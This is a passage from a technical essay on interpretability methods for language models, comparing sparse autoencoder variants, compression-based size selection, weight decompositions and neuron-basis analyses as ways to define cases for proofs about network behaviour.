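Matryoshka SAEs, which appeared earlier as a remedy for absorption, train several dictionaries inside one. The designer chooses a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < …, and the loss adds up the reconstruction error at each size:

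‖x − x̂(first m₁ latents)‖² + ‖x − x̂(first m₂ latents)‖² + …

If a broad latent stopped activating on "short" because a later latent covered that word, the smallest dictionary's error would rise. According to Martin-Linares and Ling, this design also reduces splitting and composition, but it does not guarantee that the same latents reappear in another run or at another k.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the architecture. Each latent can have a parent, and its strength is set to zero whenever the parent is inactive. An "August" latent, for example, can be active only when its parent "month" is active. Dorrell showed that an ordinary SAE at its optimum cannot contain such a strict hierarchy, so the architecture has to impose it. The restriction also reduces the number of possible activation patterns. A parent and three children have nine in a tree, compared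 with 16 if each latent could switch on and off independently.

Deciding which latents belong together is harder. Earlier methods counted one latent as the parent of another if it was active nearly every time the other was. Cao and colleagues found that a latent for times of day, active on words such as "today" and "morning", passed as the parent of a latent active on "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was also weakly active on those words. Another latent, with no meaning they could find, was active on about 20% of tokens and so passed as the parent of many unrelated latents. They therefore also require both latents' directions to point towards the child's concept, whose direction they estimate with a linear probe. By this combined standard, their SAEs contain many more valid parent-child pairs than earlier designs.

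A proof could still use the pair of time and politics, because it only needs one set of inputs to lie inside the other. But an overlap that depends on weak activations could disappear if the threshold changes slightly.

Tree SAEs don't meet the stability requirement, because the designer sets the number of levels and the number of latents in each. The number of children per parent also depends on training, which periodically moves inactive latents to parents that have accumulated a large loss, either because they are active often or because the reconstruction is poor when they are active. A parent's number of children therefore may not match the number of distinctions in the network. The tree shape is also an assumption, because a "blue square" latent can have only one parent but would fit equally well under "blue" or "square".

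Martin-Linares and Ling try to make nested dictionaries more consistent by selecting latents for their effect on the model. They start from a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They measure the effect of each latent in the innermost dictionary by multiplying its strength by the sensitivity of the model's next-token loss to its direction. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total effect as a core, train a new SAE around it, and repeat. After seven rounds, 197 latents had stayed in the core through the last two selections.

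This comes closer to grounding than selection by reconstruction does, and a core of 197 latents has fewer than 20,000 pairs. The number still depends on the 90% threshold and on the size of the innermost dictionary. Each round also starts from the previous core, so a latent that survives has not been rediscovered in an independent run. Martin-Linares and Ling carry over the encoder's weights but retrain its offsets, which help determine the inputs on which each latent is active. The same core latent could therefore define a different case in each SAE.

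### Choosing the size by compression

If no SAE design removes the need to choose a dictionary size, a general principle might determine it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed in 2024 to treat an SAE's latents as a code for compressing activations. On this view, a good SAE balances accurate reconstruction against the complexity of the description. A wider dictionary leaves smaller errors to correct, but storing it and identifying each active latent take more bits.

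The GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained allow a rough calculation of where this balance falls. Suppose that naming an active latent takes log₂ n bits, its strength takes 8 bits and each entry of the decoder takes 16. For the errors, use the standard formula for normally distributed noise, in which the cost per token grows as

(768/2) × log₂(mean squared error)

Of the eight sizes, 49,152 latents then gives the shortest description of 300 million tokens. For 10 million tokens, the best size is 24,576, because the storage needed for the dictionary is spread over fewer tokens.

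Compression picks out a size, but that size changes with the amount of data. The dictionary of 49,152 latents is also not atomic, since the meta-SAE partly broke it down. It would be a poor choice for a proof that compares every pair of latents, because the pair term would take about eight times as much computation as brute force on 300 million tokens. Finding the shortest description of the activations is therefore a different goal from finding the shortest proof about the network.

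Bereska and colleagues extend the idea to a count of effective features, which gives less weight to latents that are rarely or weakly active. Let pᵢ be latent i's share of the total activation strength over a dataset. Then

F = e^H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has a 70% share and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 latents were active on the data, but F was 5,600.

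Bereska and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on a network with 64 hidden neurons that computes simple functions of a few bits, to see how F responds to dictionary size. The largest dictionaries had 32 times as many latents as the smallest. F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if the penalty was weak, which the researchers attribute to splitting. When the penalty was very strong, the features disappeared.

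Under this formula, the effect of splitting on F depends on how much of the total strength the split latents hold. If a latent with share p of the total strength splits into three equal parts, F is multiplied by 3^p, an increase of about 1% when p is 1%. If every latent splits into three equal parts, F triples.

The best evidence that F can measure something in the network comes from two small tasks, reversing a sequence and sorting one. Trained networks and networks compiled from a written program both settled at about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. When Bereska and colleagues compressed the networks into fewer dimensions than that, performance declined and then collapsed. For most networks, though, the researchers recommend comparing F only between SAEs with the same settings, because its absolute value shifts with the settings.

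Even a stable F would not meet the coverage requirement. F gives the number of features without identifying them, so nobody could tell which inputs belong to which of the 5,600 features. It also gives little weight to rare latents, but a proof must also cover the inputs that activate them.

### Reading the weights instead of the activations

Cases derived from the weights might not depend on a particular dataset, because the weights are the same for every input. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes weights as the most natural components for an account of a network that holds in every context. The obstacle is superposition, in which a neuron contributes to several features, so the weight between two neurons mixes the connections between all of their features.

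Stochastic parameter decomposition is meant to separate this mixture. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, or components, and trains them so that, on any one input, most can be turned down by random amounts without changing the output. A case would then be the set of inputs for which a given component matters. Because the components have to add up to the network's weights and preserve its output, they are more closely tied to the network than latents that only reconstruct activations. But the designer still chooses the maximum number of components and how strongly training penalizes using many of them. Random tests also don't guarantee that every combination of reductions preserves the output, so a proof would have to show that separately.

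Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, avoid training a second model altogether. They study networks that compute logical formulas such as

(x₃ and x₆) or (x₂ and x₄) or (x₇ and x₉)

where each x is 0 or 1. A neuron can compute "x₃ and x₆" as ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. In a construction that Adler and colleagues use as an illustration, several neurons repeat this calculation, and the set of neurons acts as a code for the feature. Other features use other sets, which may overlap slightly. Adler and colleagues found such codes in small trained networks by looking at which weights are positive, negative or near zero.

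For the formula above, this method would give three conditions to check, whatever the dictionary size. That comes closer to meeting the requirements than any SAE does, but the demonstrations mostly involve logical formulas and networks with a single hidden layer. Codes that share neurons also interfere with each other, and a proof would still have to bound the resulting noise.

### Going back to neurons

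The simplest way to remove the choice of size is to use the neurons, because the architecture fixes their number. If the proof keeps all of them, there is also no reconstruction error. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but several results from 2026 challenge that view.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do, and built a method for tracing a model's computations through them. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic examples of mixed neurons. For example, one neuron in an image model responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata argues that it detects a pointed shape common to both. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's preliminary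 estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B, which treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". By these estimates, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. It reports that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in a Llama model is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs cover two unrelated subjects, but it does one thing to the output, which is to add "John".

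The John neuron suggests a way to define cases by what the network computes. If later layers use only the added "John", a single argument can cover both kinds of question, however different the texts are. An SAE with a separate latent for each subject would produce two cases where the proof needs one.

Researchers still disagree about whether neurons are atomic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) sort each neuron's behaviour into modes. They find that most neurons have one mode but some have several. One neuron responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A proof that treated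 this neuron as a single case would need an argument that covers both.

A larger difficulty is that many neurons act together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes a test by Tigges and colleagues on a Qwen model whose layers process each token with only some of their groups of neurons, called experts. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. But 320 active neurons form about 51,000 pairs, compared with 190 for a crosscoder with k = 20. The 2.9% is also an average, not a guarantee, so a proof would need to allow for error from the neurons it left out.

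inneratom-ai then held the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and tested 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Other things being equal, the number of active pairs would rise about 400-fold.

Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda raised a similar concern that even if researchers understand some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron could play a different role in combination with others. A proof has to rule out any such role.

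The neuron count depends on neither the dictionary nor what the network has learned. A network with random weights has as many neurons as a trained one with the same architecture. The modular addition network has 512 neurons, but four cases were enough to bound its error. Wu and colleagues' networks all had the same architecture, and therefore the same number of neurons, but only about half had enough symmetry for a useful bound.

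### Choosing a size for the task

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. Based on their results, they advise trying SAEs of several sizes and using the one that best suits the task, such as steering a model or removing knowledge from it. They acknowledge that their methods do not identify the right size for a given task, and that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

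This advice is more precise for a proof, because the theorem and the bound define the task. One can train crosscoders of several sizes, build a proof from each, and keep the shortest one that reaches the bound. Its length is a useful upper limit on L*(b) even if the latents are not canonical, because the proof's soundness does not depend on whether anyone else would have chosen the same cases.

The pragmatic position does not support a statement such as "this network has 1,536 cases". A more informative report would give the unit counted, n and k, the bound, the proof length, and the results for several sizes and at least two seeds. Using more than one seed matters because a count can be reproducible when the latents behind it are not, as in the dictionaries that Peng and colleagues retrained.

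If the number of activation patterns grows with dictionary size but the bound stays the same, the extra cases are probably refinements that the theorem does not need. If the bound tightens, the new cases may reflect distinctions in the network's computation, but the improvement may also come from lower reconstruction error. Merging the new cases while keeping the larger dictionary's reconstruction would help separate these two explanations.

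Nobody can yet draw an informative curve of this kind for a whole language model, because the crosscoder bounds are vacuous at every size tried so far. A single MLP layer, where the bound is not vacuous, would be a practical place to start.
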